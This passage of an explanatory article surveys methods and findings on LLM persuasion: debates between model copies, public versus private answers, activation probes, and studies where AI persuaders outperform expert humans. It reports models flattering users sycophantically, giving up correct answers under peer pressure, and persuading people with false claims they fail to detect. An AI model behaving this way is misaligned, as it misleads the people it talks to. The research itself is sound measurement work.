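|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text that doesn't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The adoption rates are too high to apply to ordinary debates, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed prone to giving up a correct answer. The differences between conditions are more informative. Compared with showing GPT-4o the wrong answer alone, adding an explanation for that answer raised the adoption rate by 22.6 percentage points, while adding generic text that didn't address the question raised it by 13.8 points. Adding generic text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the wrong answer. All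 three models adopted the wrong answer more often with a specific explanation than with generic text, but the explanations were also about 100 tokens longer.

An experimenter can check for this with a filler control, which keeps the other side's rating but replaces its reasons with irrelevant text of about the same length. If the filler run in the invented example reached 62% consensus, only 8 of the 15 points would depend on the content of the arguments.

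The choice of filler matters. Qian repeated a neutral procedural sentence until it roughly matched the length of the real argument. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems, which looks more like an argument. They warn that this filler may also pass on useful methods of calculation.

### When deference is reasonable

When a well-informed peer disagrees with a model, the peer's answer is evidence that the model is wrong, even before the peer gives an argument. Treating deference as a source of error to subtract may therefore seem unfair.

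Suppose two models, A and B, answer questions that each have two possible answers. A is right 60% of the time, B is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only A is right on 12% of questions (0.6 × 0.2), and only B is right on 32% (0.4 × 0.8). B is therefore right in 32 of every 44 disagreements, or 73%. If A is given B's accuracy, it should adopt B's answer when they disagree, even if B offers no argument.

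A model has less reason to defer to the majority when the other debaters are copies of itself. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so four matching answers may be little better evidence than one. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that in debates among ten copies of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, copies adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. The debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as letting each copy correct itself alone, and their accuracy was equal or lower.

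When questions have right answers, recording whether each change went from wrong to right or from right to wrong shows whether deference helped. Hao and colleagues counted the changes in GPT-4o's answers this way.

| When the answer changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When merely asked again | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Stable when asked again, but adopted a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
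| Kept its answer until it saw the reasoning, then adopted a peer's | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Copies that changed their answers out of deference went from wrong to right slightly more often than from right to wrong. Among those persuaded by the reasoning instead, slightly more went from right to wrong, although a difference of 20 could easily be chance. An argument that demonstrably caused a change therefore didn't necessarily improve the answer. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time, whether the copies had read each other's reasoning or only reconsidered.

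The raw counts understate how selectively copies deferred to their peers, because nearly half of the stable copies that started out wrong had no peer with the right answer to adopt. When at least one peer had it, 349 of 920 wrong copies (38%) switched to it. Of the 1,466 copies that started out right, 295 (20%) switched to a peer's wrong answer. Adjusting for how many peers shared the copy's first answer changes the rates to 33% and 24%. So GPT-4o did somewhat better than blind imitation without reading any reasons, perhaps because it could check an answer once it had seen it.

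The number of peers with the right answer still had a large effect. Hao and colleagues constructed the peers' answers for copies that had started out wrong. When one of four peers was right, 14.0% of these copies ended up right, compared with 61.2% when two were right and 89.2% when three were.

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted changes both toward and away from the correct answer in groups of three copies of the same model. Llama-3.1-8B groups turned 8.5% of their initially correct majorities into wrong ones, compared with 2.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 groups. Revision rates alone would not have shown this difference, because the two models revised their answers at similar rates, 72.6% for Llama and 70.5% for Sonnet.

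Li and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if every group had kept its initial majority answer. In 6,525 debates among open models, this would have prevented 251 changes from right to wrong but lost 804 from wrong to right, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. That is a good reason not to train or instruct models to ignore each other. It doesn't show that deference produced the corrections, though, because keeping the initial answer also rules out corrections that models would have made by reconsidering on their own.

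To separate the two, Li and colleagues ran a form of reconsideration control in which each copy revised its answer alone. Across 12 repeated settings, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. When ties instead earned the expected score of a random pick among the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate than debate to 0.4 points more accurate. Much of the benefit of having peers therefore came from breaking ties.

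Counting changes in each direction only partly tests whether deference is reasonable. It shows whether deferring made the target more accurate over a set of questions, but a model that copies every answer it sees will also do well if its peers are usually right. Counting also doesn't work for the moral dilemmas in Liu and colleagues' debates, which have no right answers. An experimenter could instead vary what the target knows about the other side, for example by describing that side as well informed about the dispute in some runs and poorly informed in others. If the target's deference is reasonable, it should give way more often when the other side is described as well informed. If it gives way equally often in both cases, it is probably just agreeing.

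## Checking whether the target's view changed or only its answer

If the controls show that B's arguments moved A from 2 to 4 in the wedding debate, A's 4 is good evidence of what A will answer at that point in that conversation. It is weaker evidence of what A would answer if B couldn't see the reply, or of what A would do if asked to help settle the dispute. Social psychologists similarly distinguish public compliance, which is going along with others in what one says, from private acceptance of their view.

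Several checks help tell the two apart. The cheapest takes one extra question, and the most demanding requires access to the model's internal workings.

### Asking again in private

The final decision in the test by Bozdag and colleagues is a simple check of whether the target's view changed or only its answer. At this step, agreement with false claims fell with every persuader model, while agreement with subjective claims fell only when Claude 3 Haiku was the persuader. Had the test stopped one question earlier, it would have counted these cases as persuasion, even where the persuader had drifted towards the target's view.

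A stricter version puts the final question in a separate request and hides the answer from the other side. This request must still include the transcript, because a debate doesn't change a model's parameters. Without the transcript, the target will return to its starting position, apart from random variation, however good the arguments were.

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used private questions of this kind. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them were told to argue for the same false answer. After every round, the other copies answered the question privately, in a request that included the last five rounds of discussion. Across six models, 0.6% of these copies ended on the false answer when nobody argued for it, and 60.5% did when three copies argued for it.

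With three copies arguing for the false answer, the others gave it privately in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. If they had only been complying, they would have endorsed it more often in public than in private. Part of the gap comes from the format, because a participant in an open discussion can hedge or change the subject, while a private question calls for an answer. Debaters have less room to hedge when they are asked for a rating every turn. Still, the result is a good reason to ask the private question after deadlocks too, since a debater that holds out in public may have changed its answer in private.

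*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) applies the same idea to debates between two models with opposing roles, comparing each model's public stance with its off-the-record one. Some descriptions of the models' relationship made one debater more willing to agree in public, and the off-the-record stance is most useful in those cases.

### Whether the starting rating is stable

A change in rating means little if the starting rating was unreliable. Bozdag and colleagues asked GPT-4o and four other targets to rate the subjective claims five more times each.

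| Target | Recorded rating matched the most common repeat | Average standard deviation of the repeats | Average gap between recorded rating and mean repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 0.49 | 1.13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 0.03 | 0.31 |

Bozdag and colleagues conclude that all the models except Llama-3.1-8B hold consistent opinions, because those models' ratings hardly differed across five repeats. But GPT-4o's repeats were almost always identical, so a starting rating produced in the same way should have matched them for well over 90% of claims. The actual starting rating matched for only 66%. Random variation can't explain that gap, so the two ways of asking probably differed, for example in the wording or in the message that the target wrote with its opening rating. Llama-3.1-8B's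 match rate of 16% is even below the 20% expected from picking one of the five ratings at random.

A model can answer consistently under one prompt and still have a misleading starting position, so repeated measurements of that position should use the debate's opening prompt. If a target's recorded rating often differs by one step from its usual rating, a one-step change in a single debate is weak evidence of persuasion.

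Researchers can also check whether a model's readiness to change its answers is stable. Li and colleagues challenged each answer with eight prompts, combining four strengths of counterargument with two social settings, and recorded how often the model changed its answer. Repeating the test gave a reliability of 0.76, where 1 means perfectly repeatable scores.

### Reading the transcripts

Twelve graduate students read 125 of the conversations in Bozdag and colleagues' study and judged the target's position from its messages. Their judgements matched the target's own ratings 76% of the time when positions were grouped into agree, neutral and disagree.

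Some matches would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when there are no more matches than chance would produce, and 1 when every judgement matches. Theirs was 0.63, which implies that about 35% would have matched by chance. On the full five-point scale, readers and targets differed by half a step on average, mostly between neighbouring ratings such as "oppose" and "completely oppose".

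The sample covered all 25 pairings of persuader and target but only five claims, so it provides little evidence about how the match varies between topics.

Bozdag and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify almost 5,000 final messages. Its labels matched the targets' ratings in 95% of cases for subjective claims and 87% for false ones. One mismatch involved the claim that eating watermelon seeds makes watermelons grow in your stomach. Llama-3.3-70B gave this claim its highest rating, but in its message it argued only that the statement could be a useful teaching tool if presented as a joke and followed by the facts. The rating alone would suggest that the model had accepted the claim.

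These checks show whether the target's rating matches its message. They can't detect sycophancy, because a target that agrees without being persuaded will usually write an agreeable message and give a matching rating.

### A choice that commits the model

Politeness alone is a less likely explanation for the target's answer when it must choose between concrete options. Bozdag and colleagues tried two kinds of choice. In the first, they restated the five ratings as sentences, such as "I completely support the claim", and asked the target to pick one. Its choice and its final rating fell on the same side in over 90% of cases in most settings, but on false claims the figure was only 69% for Llama-3.3-70B and 72% for Claude 3 Haiku.

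The second check was a multiple-choice factual question whose options were the correct answer, the false answer from the debate and up to two other wrong answers. Depending on the model, the target both supported the false claim and picked the false answer in 64–78% of cases. These are almost certainly percentages of the conversations that ended in support. If so, 22–36% of the apparent conversions failed this check. GPT-4o-mini had the highest figure, 77.67%, yet it was among the hardest models to persuade of falsehoods.

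Picking a letter has no consequences for the target, so it is still close to a self-report. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks in which each action implied a position. For example, a model that supports veganism might be expected to choose a vegan restaurant. They compared what the models said and did before and after debates about moral dilemmas and safety questions.

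| Model | Changed its stated position | Changed its action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |

Three of the models changed their statements more often than their actions, while Claude did the reverse. If both columns cover the same cases, Claude must have changed its action but not its statement in at least 15% of them. Statements and actions could have changed together much less often than the percentages suggest, so a test should report how often they did. It should also repeat the tasks without a debate, because actions, like ratings, vary between requests.

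In longer one-sided conversations, Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated positions early, while their actions kept changing for more rounds. Scoring a short debate only on ratings could miss these later changes in actions. In the wedding debate, the experimenter could ask A to draft an apology and see whether A writes it for the man or for the friend.

### Why rising confidence isn't conviction

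The ratings at the end of Liu and colleagues' debates may be near-certain only because the debaters' written reasoning had already indicated the number. A rating repeated from an earlier turn is also easy to predict. Asking for the number before any reasoning would avoid the first problem. Researchers could also have the model write its reasoning from scratch 20 times and count how often it reaches the same rating.

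The probabilities of the words in the argument aren't a good substitute. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for an essay's score, another criticized the argument, and GPT-5-mini judged the reasoning of both. The average correlation between word probabilities and judged quality was 0.335 for the supporter and 0.177 for the critic, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even these figures overstate the relationship, because the researchers tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the strongest correlations.

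The supporter's words were also more predictable than the critic's through most of the response. A debater that stops objecting and starts agreeing might therefore appear more confident only because agreement is easier to predict. The experiment covered only essay scoring and one family of models, so this needs testing on other tasks and model families.

Asking models how confident they are can produce inflated answers. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models held 60 policy debates and bet privately on their own chance of winning. The average bet rose from 72.9% in the opening round to 83.3% in the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more by the end, although only one could win.

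Models' confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2% even when they debated identical copies of themselves. When told their chance of winning was exactly 50%, they started at 50% on average but still finished at 57.1%. Prompting them to consider how the opponent could win reduced the rise to about three percentage points. These bets measure confidence in winning, not in the truth of a claim, but they show that both sides of an argument can grow more confident without either gaining an advantage.

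Raw confidence scores also often fail to show which debater knows more, as *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found. An experimenter who reports confidence should at least measure it in the reconsideration control too. If it rises just as much there, the other side's arguments didn't cause the rise.

### Looking inside the model

When a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, for example that the target has been persuaded. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples and leave the model unchanged.

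In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on about 100 artificial conversations for each label. The probes could often detect whether persuasion had succeeded and at which turn. When people tried to persuade each other to donate to charity, the clearest evidence of persuasion came around the middle of the conversation, where the listener usually announced a decision. In conversations between models, it came in the last turn or two. The probes also identified appeals to credibility, emotion and logic, but their estimates of personality were less reliable.

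However, these probes used the activations of a separate small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it processed finished transcripts. They therefore picked up what a reader could detect in the text and made some of the same mistakes a reader would. In one failed attempt at persuasion, the estimated chance of success jumped when the speakers wished each other a nice day. Probes like these can search thousands of transcripts for turning points with little compute, but their results aren't evidence of the target's internal state.

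In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the target model's activations. They asked models questions such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer Madrid, the model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. Scripted participants then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Just as the model began to answer again, Ni and Zou translated its activations into the words it was close to producing and checked whether Spain was among the top 100. They then subtracted the rate at which an unrelated country appeared there.

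After the models gave in to three participants, the original country was still detectable in three of the four tested. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 24 for Gemma-4-E4B, but only 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The 85-point difference rests on few cases because Qwen3.5-4B gave in on only 8% of questions.

A trace of Spain in the activations doesn't prove that the model still treated Madrid as the answer. The models that gave in also represented the wrong answer's country, and they could work out Spain again from the question. When Ni and Zou strengthened the original country's representation, the two Qwen models returned to their first answer but Gemma didn't. This suggests that a detectable representation doesn't always control a model's answer.

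The meaning of an internal signal can also change during a debate. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), information that a model represents as factual at the start may be represented as non-factual by the end. With a probe trained on opening turns, a change in how the model encodes information might therefore look like a change of view. Including facts unrelated to the debate is a useful safeguard, because the representations of unrelated facts generally stayed the same in that study.

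### Whether "belief" is the right word

Researchers use the word "belief" in different ways. Geng and colleagues define a model's beliefs by its answers and actions, but acknowledge that these may not match an internal belief. Huang and colleagues use "belief" for what a private answer is meant to reflect. Ni and Zou avoid the word and call the signal they found "a represented premise, not a belief".

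The dispute is about whether a belief is a pattern in what someone says and does, or an inner state that produces the pattern. People attribute beliefs to each other mostly from behaviour, which is a reason to say a model believes something if it gives the same answer in private and under new wording, and makes choices that fit that answer. But a model's answers can depend heavily on the prompt, and its activations can represent two incompatible premises at once, in which case it may have no single state that counts as its belief.

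The checks are worth running whether belief is only a pattern of behaviour or something more. If it is only a pattern, they measure how much of it is present. Either way, they measure how far a changed answer carries over to other situations. A company needs that information if it wants to know whether one faulty agent will lead others to take the wrong action.

### What to check before reporting persuasion

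A consensus rate needs no further checks if the report presents it only as agreement between stated ratings. To present it as persuasion, an experimenter needs the control runs, repeated starting ratings, a private final question to both debaters, and a sample of transcripts read by people. To claim that the debate changed what a model will do, the experimenter also needs a task in which the model makes a real choice. Confidence scores and probes can add evidence, but they can't replace any of these checks.

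The private question can change the self-alignment rate as well as the consensus rate. In the invented test with controls, 70 of 100 full debates ended in consensus: 38 on A's starting position, 24 on B's and 8 on a compromise. Suppose that 12 of A's wins, two of B's and one compromise no longer count as consensus after the private answers are checked. The consensus rate falls from 70% to 55%. A's self-alignment rate falls from 54% to 47% (26/55) and B's rises from 34% to 40% (22/55), so A's apparent advantage shrinks from 20 percentage points to 7.

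The control runs need the same private question. If asking it lowers consensus in the position-only run from 55% to 45%, the arguments account for 10 percentage points of agreement instead of 15. Comparing the debate's confirmed 55% with the position-only run's unconfirmed 55% would wrongly suggest that the arguments had no effect.

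## Running the test on people

When the target is a model, an experimenter can start the debate and both controls from the same saved position. They can't reset a person this way, because people remember arguments they have read. The experimenter therefore has to use different people for the controls and randomly assign who gets which conversation.

### From ratings to an effect

The basic procedure has six steps:

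1. Each participant rates the claim, preferably by answering several questions on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A program assigns the participant at random to a persuasive conversation or a control conversation.
3. The participant answers the same questions again.
4. The participant gets a chance to act on the claim, for example by signing a petition, and the experimenter records what they do.
5. Some weeks later, the experimenter asks everyone in both groups for a new rating.
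6. At the end, the experimenter explains the purpose of the study and corrects any false claims that the persuader made.

The following results are invented, with 500 people in each group.

| | Persuasive conversation | Control conversation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement before | 42 | 41 | |
| Average agreement after | 53 | 43 | |
| Change | +11 | +2 | 9 points |
| Change from the first rating, four weeks later | +4 | +1 | 3 points |
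| Signed the petition | 30% | 22% | 8 points |

Agreement rose by 11 points after the persuasive conversation and by 2 points in the control group, where nobody argued with the participants, so the effect of the persuasive conversation is 9 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval is about ±2.5 points. The interval for the petition is about ±5.4 points.

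Researchers report both results in percentage points, but the 8 points are a share of people, while the 9 points are a distance on the rating scale. An average rise of 9 could mean that everyone moved by 9 points or that a tenth of the group moved by 90, so a report should also show how individual changes were distributed.

People who drop out can undo the benefit of random assignment. If those who dislike arguments leave the persuasive conversation, the rest will seem easier to persuade than people in general. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, between 3.5% and 5% of participants left each experiment before giving a final answer, and the dropout rate differed between groups in two of the four experiments. The researchers recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who had left, and the AI still persuaded people more than the human persuaders did.

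### What the control group does

The control conversation in that study was a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. This accounts for the effects of taking part in a study and chatting with an AI, but not for the effect of thinking about the issue.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tried to account for that too. They asked 616 people to rate their view of feminism from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). The control group then recorded a short statement of their views. The others talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. Depending on the group, the model had instructions to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, that it had gone too far, or to discuss the topic without an assigned position.

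Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model took that side, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the other. When the model had no assigned position, it still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

A control conversation should therefore be about a different topic. An open conversation about the same topic would have been a misleading control, because it would lower the estimate of the first effect to about 0.59 points and raise the estimate of the second to about 0.75, reversing their order.

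### Who moved, the person or the model?

With people, the consensus rate is the share of conversations in which the person and the model end with the same rating. The experimenter therefore has to ask the model for its rating too. Persuasion researchers rarely do this because they treat the model only as a source of influence.

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recorded both sides. They recruited 266 adults in the United States and gave each of them one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated the topic with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. The researchers instructed the model to oppose the participant's first answer, and in one of the groups they also gave it personal details about the participant. The control group read a single opposing statement and could search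 the web.

After each debate, the researchers gave GPT-4o the conversation and asked it for a rating. The table shows the results on a five-point scale.

| | Read a statement | Debated GPT-4o | Debated personalized GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the person's change | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Average size of the model's change | 0 (fixed text) | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Average gap before the debate | | 3.46 | 3.54 |
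| Average gap after the debate | | 1.71 | 1.65 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted while the model's output changed substantially. People who debated the standard model changed their ratings by only 0.12 steps more than people who read a statement, which could easily be chance. In that group of 84, the gap between person and model narrowed mainly because the model moved in 44 debates, and mainly because the person moved in 22. Measuring only how much the gap narrowed could therefore overstate how much GPT-4o persuaded people.

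But the measure of people's change ignores direction, so someone who moves away from the model counts the same as someone who moves towards it. The change in the gap gives a minimum for how far people moved towards the model on average. In the standard group, the gap shrank by 1.75 steps. The model's movement accounts for at most 1.19 of these, so people moved at least 0.56 steps towards it. The same calculation gives at least 0.41 steps for the personalized group.

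Judging by the published estimates, the gap hardly changed in the control group, so movements towards and away from the statement must have roughly cancelled out. Debating GPT-4o therefore seems to have persuaded people by around half a step, even though the model moved further than they did. Some caution is needed because the paper reports 259 people after exclusions, but its three groups add up to 249.

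Calculating the self-alignment rate requires both the model's starting position and its final one. In this study the researchers chose GPT-4o's side, so a fall in self-alignment would show only that the model abandoned the side it was assigned. The same is true of debates between models with assigned sides.

If the persuader is told never to concede, every consensus will be on its side and the self-alignment rate will be 100% by design. The overall win rate is more useful in that case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a similar measure. Among people who initially opposed the position they were assigned to discuss, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders. Some people cross the midpoint of a scale without any persuasion, so such figures should appear alongside the share of the control group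 that also crossed it.

### AI against expert persuaders

The first three experiments in that study measured attitudes in 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, then typed messages to a persuader for a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were instructed to persuade by providing information.

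The researchers gave the human side considerable help. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy positions and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best persuaders could win £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of the 56 debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

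| Human persuaders | Effect against control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over every group was statistically significant. Once the researchers allowed for chance, no individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The debaters improved by one point with coaching, which was too small a change to distinguish from no improvement.

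These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. Canvassers may do better face to face, and a friend or a doctor may persuade people who would resist both a stranger and an AI.

### Effect per turn, word or minute

Efficiency, the average number of turns to consensus, doesn't work well as a measure for people. Many people who find an argument convincing still don't adopt the persuader's exact rating, so averaging only the conversations that reach consensus would miss most of the persuasion. A better measure is the effect relative to control, divided by the turns, words or time it took.

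In the same study, the AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held some of the AI persuaders to roughly human length and speed, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared (95% interval for the difference: −1.7 to +1.6).

| | AI | AI at human length and speed | Coached debaters |
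|---|---|---|---|
| Effect against control, in points | 13.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Average number of turns | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Effect per turn | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Effect per 100 words | 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Time the other person spent waiting for replies | a few seconds | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |

The last three rows are approximate figures calculated from the published averages. The unconstrained AI was the least efficient per word, about as efficient as the debaters per turn, and far ahead on reply time. For someone planning a campaign, the number of words matters least, because a model produces them for almost nothing, while the other person's attention is scarce.

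These ratios don't measure how much persuasion one more turn would add. The first few arguments may account for most of the persuasion. Participants could also end a conversation after the second turn, so the longer conversations may have involved more receptive people. To measure the effect of an extra turn, an experimenter would have to assign conversation length at random.

The restriction changed both length and speed, so we can't tell which mattered. The researchers think the drop in factual claims, from about 37 to 12 per conversation, explains the result. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in effect. Counting only accurate claims reduced this to 75%.

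Accuracy made little difference to the participants either. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A test on people should therefore include fact-checking the conversations, because the ratings and the participants' impressions won't show whether a persuader succeeded by inventing facts.

### Donations and petitions

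The fourth experiment measured real donations. Its 2,888 participants chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, with an AI discussing something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to Claude than to a canvasser, and those who gave also gave more. The study tested Claude with instructions to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in earlier research.

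A test that measures only attitudes may rank persuaders incorrectly if the aim is to predict action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments, with 8,000 and 9,950 responses, in which AI models encouraged people to sign real British petitions. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

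The researchers then compared each condition's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

With so few conditions, these correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval is roughly −0.5 to +0.5 for the first and −0.6 to +0.8 for the second, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support, but it was the worst of the eight for signatures, at 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies did best for signatures, at 23.7 points.

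The correlations compare conditions, and they suggest that you can't predict which prompt will produce the most signatures from knowing which one changes opinions most. Individual participants who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign than those who didn't.

One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. Debate tests deliberately start with disagreement, and a test that recruits only opponents of a claim would miss a persuader that is mainly good at getting supporters to act.

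### Months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* recontacted its participants in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on attitudes gave new ratings, five to ten months after their conversations. Earlier follow-ups of conversations with AI, including the one in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's study of conspiracy beliefs, took place after one or two months.

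| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

The AI was still ahead, but only by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, people received a new bonus about four and a half months later, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

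Whether the remaining effect of 1.9 points matters depends on how often people have such conversations. The effect of one conversation fades to almost nothing, but nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The follow-up also makes it less likely that participants were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear in the original ratings, because they would probably not have continued to do so for months.

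### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants in total. The combined difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no detectable difference in persuasiveness.

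The estimates varied much more than chance would explain, with 76% of the variation between them not due to sampling error (a measure called *I*²). The average of 0.02 therefore combines situations in which models did better with situations in which people did, and it can't be used to predict the result for any particular model or setting.

The review's search ended in May 2025, so it covers none of the newer models in the contest with debaters and canvassers. Five of its 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 compare single messages, and the other five come from conversations. Two of the conversation estimates are from Salvi and colleagues' live debates with GPT-4, and in one of them the model had information about its opponent.

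The single messages may also have removed the models' main advantage, which is the ability to supply far more information than a person. All the messages were under 500 words, and most were under 200. When the later study restricted its AI to human message lengths and speeds, the AI and the coached debaters were also about equally persuasive, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

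Hölbling and colleagues tried to identify what made the difference by analysing the model, the subject and the format together. Conversations favoured the models more than single messages did, by about half a standard deviation. But the analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit chance patterns, so it is little more than a reasonable hint that the format matters.

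### Ratings after every message

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation don't show when people changed their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate a claim from 0 to 100 after every message from GPT-5, usually over four turns.

They sorted 84 of these conversations into two groups by how people's positions changed along the way. In 44 of them, people ended only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. In the other 40, people moved a long way toward it early on, then drifted partly back, ending about 44 points closer. The overall average was about 23 points, which doesn't describe either group well.

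The method divides conversations into as many groups as the researcher requests, so it would have found two groups in almost any data. Moore and colleagues say the division mostly reflects how far people moved. The drift back is more useful than the grouping for designing a test, because a conversation that ended after the second turn might have exaggerated the effect.

The size of the effect is less certain than its timing. The control group had only nine people, compared with 162 across the three persuasive groups, and the researchers recruited some groups at different times.

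Asking for a rating after every message can also influence the answers, since people may want to seem consistent. An experimenter can check this by asking a random half of the participants for ratings only before and after the conversation. If the average final ratings are the same in both halves, the extra questions probably didn't affect them.

### When the model flatters people

A sycophantic model might be more persuasive, if people are more open to someone who praises them. Frantzi and colleagues looked for sycophancy in their spoken conversations about feminism. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether GPT-4o had avoided any real challenge to the participant's opinion, either by agreeing or by softening its objections until they were negligible.

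By this standard, GPT-4o was sycophantic in 98% of conversations when it had no assigned position and in about 87% when it had one. Participants in the sycophantic conversations didn't change their opinions any more or less than the others. But they felt the model agreed with them more, and they rated it as more persuasive.

This is only weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy. The 95% interval for its effect is about half a point in either direction on the 11-point scale, which is wider than some of the effects of the conversations. The researchers also didn't decide which participants got a sycophantic model. A better experiment would randomly assign each participant an agreeable or a blunt version of the same persuader.

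GPT-4o shifted people's views much more when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough than when it argued the opposite, yet participants found it about equally persuasive in both roles. People's judgments of how convincing a model was are therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether they changed their minds.

The difference between the two roles is also a reason to have a persuader argue both sides with people, as with models. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the participants who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7% when it argued the other side. The model may argue better for positions close to its default, or good arguments for "too far" may be harder to find, but one topic isn't enough to tell which.

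### Model targets as stand-ins for people

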